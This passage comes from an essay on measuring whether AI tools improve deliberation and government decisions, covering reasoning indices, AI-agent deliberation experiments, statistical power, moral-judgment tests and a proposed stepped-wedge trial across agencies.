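Kreia Umbelino and Veri also used the index to compare 54 language models with 526 people from 24 deliberations. According to Flechtner, the people averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. But 31 of the models did about as well as people on average, and newer or larger models weren't reliably better. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because the people had just deliberated, while the models answered the survey without seeing the discussion. Veri and Kreia Umbelino have since written a chapter on the subject for a handbook that Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*.

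Flechtner let models deliberate too, in 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents. A third of the runs had no discussion and served as a baseline:

| | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0–4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Rise in the DRI | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |

The quality scores came from an automated measure related to the Discourse Quality Index. The AI groups scored nearly as high as people, but their reasoning improved only about a third as much and got worse on some ethically contested topics. The agents also began with similar views, so they had fewer differences to reconcile. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave them more varied views based on those of real citizens, and the index still didn't rise.

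Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The results also concern AI that deliberates in place of people. To test a bounded tool, researchers would have to give it to human groups and compare how much their scores rose with and without it. Flechtner suggests using the index in this way to evaluate the Habermas Machine.

### Countries

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) publishes a deliberative component index for nearly every country. Experts judge whether political leaders give reasons for their positions, appeal to the common good, respect counterarguments and consult widely, and whether the public takes part in debate. A statistical model combines their answers into a score between 0 and 1.

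The score can show that a country's public debate has collapsed, but it would be nearly useless for evaluating a tool. A country gets one score a year, and an election or a war could easily change it more than an argument-mapping program would. The experts' standards may also change over time. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that growing pessimism among experts could explain part of the apparent worldwide decline in democracy. More fundamentally, the index measures how leaders argue and consult, and leaders can do both well and still make a foolish decision.

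A better option might be to give the DRI survey to a new random sample of citizens every year. That would show whether the public's policy preferences fit its reasons better over time, but not what caused any change.

### Why outcomes are a weak guide

Judging decisions by how they turn out would be simpler, but outcomes depend partly on luck. If the minister lets her ban lapse after excellent advice that the chance of an accident is 2%, and an accident then happens, she may still have decided well. Forecasters can reduce this problem by averaging Brier scores over hundreds of questions, but governments make few major decisions, and each is different.

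Assume for now that experts can tell without error whether a decision was sound, given what officials knew when they made it. Suppose that 60% of decisions are sound without a tool and 65% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, researchers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

decisions in each group, or roughly 3,000 altogether. A ministry that makes ten major decisions a year would need about three centuries.

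Improvements in judgment are much harder to detect from outcomes than from the soundness of the decisions themselves. If sound decisions turn out well 80% of the time and unsound ones 60% of the time, a tool that raises the share of sound decisions from 60% to 65% raises the share of good outcomes only from 72% to 73%. Detecting that difference takes about 31,000 decisions in each group.

Real experts also make mistakes. If they correctly classify three quarters of both sound and unsound decisions, they will report a rise from 55% to 57.5%, and researchers will need about 6,200 decisions in each group. Scoring decisions on a scale helps, because a verdict of sound or unsound discards information. Researchers could then detect an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations with about 400 decisions in each group, and one as large as SWARM's 1.37 with about ten. A small trial could therefore detect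 a very large improvement, but a tool that shows no effect in such a trial may still be worth having.

### Moral judgment

These calculations assume that experts agree on what a sound decision is. They may agree that the minister misread a forecast but disagree about how much risk she should be allowed to impose on future generations. Those who share her moral views will tend to call her decision wise. Researchers could instead use tests that don't require them to choose a moral theory.

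One measure of wiser judgment is consistency. To test it, some officials could judge a policy described as their own country's while others judge the same policy described as a rival's. If the verdicts differ and nobody can give a reason, the officials' judgment is flawed. But consistency is an imperfect measure, since a fanatic can be perfectly consistent and a thoughtful person may hold conflicting principles because she sees some merit in each.

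Another measure is whether a view survives the best arguments against it. Stubborn people would pass this test too easily, so researchers should also ask them to explain the opposing case well enough to satisfy its supporters. Researchers could also vary the order of the arguments. If 70% of people support a ban when they hear the case for it last, but only 45% do when they hear that case first, many of them are responding to the order rather than the arguments.

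Researchers could also ask people years later whether they still endorse a decision and the way they made it. People would have more experience to judge by, but they would also have got used to whatever happened. A society that let AI companies shape its values might later approve of their influence. Asking the people who lost out would help, as would having everyone write down beforehand what would make them regret the decision.

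*DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as its standard. In its experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six language models. Their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as those of people in earlier deliberative polls, which is some evidence that the models were not manipulating them.

These tests are better at exposing poor moral reasoning than at confirming good reasoning, because a society could pass all of them and still defend slavery, as Aristotle did.

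### A trial that governments could run

For factual and strategic judgment, at least, a government could run a proper experiment. It could give a tool to its agencies in random order, a design known as a stepped-wedge trial. Every agency gets the tool eventually, which makes it easier to persuade them to take part. With 24 agencies, the timetable might be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
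|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies 1–8 | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Agencies 9–16 | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
| Agencies 17–24 | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

If each agency logs 40 decisions a year, the trial produces 1,920 decisions with the tool and 1,920 without it. It would work as follows:

1. The researchers and agencies agree in advance which decisions count, so that officials can't leave out the embarrassing ones.
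2. Before making each decision, officials record the options, their reasons, and the probability of each important result.
3. Staff remove names, dates and any mention of the tool, and put every file into the same format.
4. At least two trained raters score each file without knowing whether the agency had the tool.
5. Researchers later score the forecasts against what happened. They also check how often officials used the tool and whether it changed their choice.

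The common format matters because AI tends to write polished prose, which raters might mistake for good reasoning. Keeping records might itself improve decisions, but every agency keeps them throughout, so the trial would still measure what the tool adds.

The simple calculation above is too optimistic for this design, because decisions within one agency tend to resemble each other and the trial can compare agencies with and without the tool only in years 2 and 3. So the trial might detect a moderate improvement but miss a rise from 60% to 65%. It would suit bodies that make many similar decisions, such as regulators and planning authorities, but a tool that helped them might not help a cabinet decide about superintelligence.

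Nobody appears to have published a trial like this for an AI tool. The experiments on SWARM and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses compared how analysts handled set problems, not what agencies decided. A 2021 study by the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues came closer because it measured real government decisions. They randomly chose Brazilian mayors to learn about research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments, and the mayors who did were about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. The study shows that governments will take part in such experiments and sometimes act on evidence. But the researchers already knew which policy they were looking for, so they didn't have to measure judgment in general.

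American intelligence agencies already have some of what the trial requires. According to Marcoci and colleagues, two evaluators independently rate each report they review, and a third checks the ratings. In 2008 a senior official, Thomas Fingar, said that data on thousands of reports showed analysis was improving, but he had no comparison group, so he couldn't know why. The office that rates the reports could give teams of analysts an AI critic or forecaster in random order and keep rating their reports as it does now.
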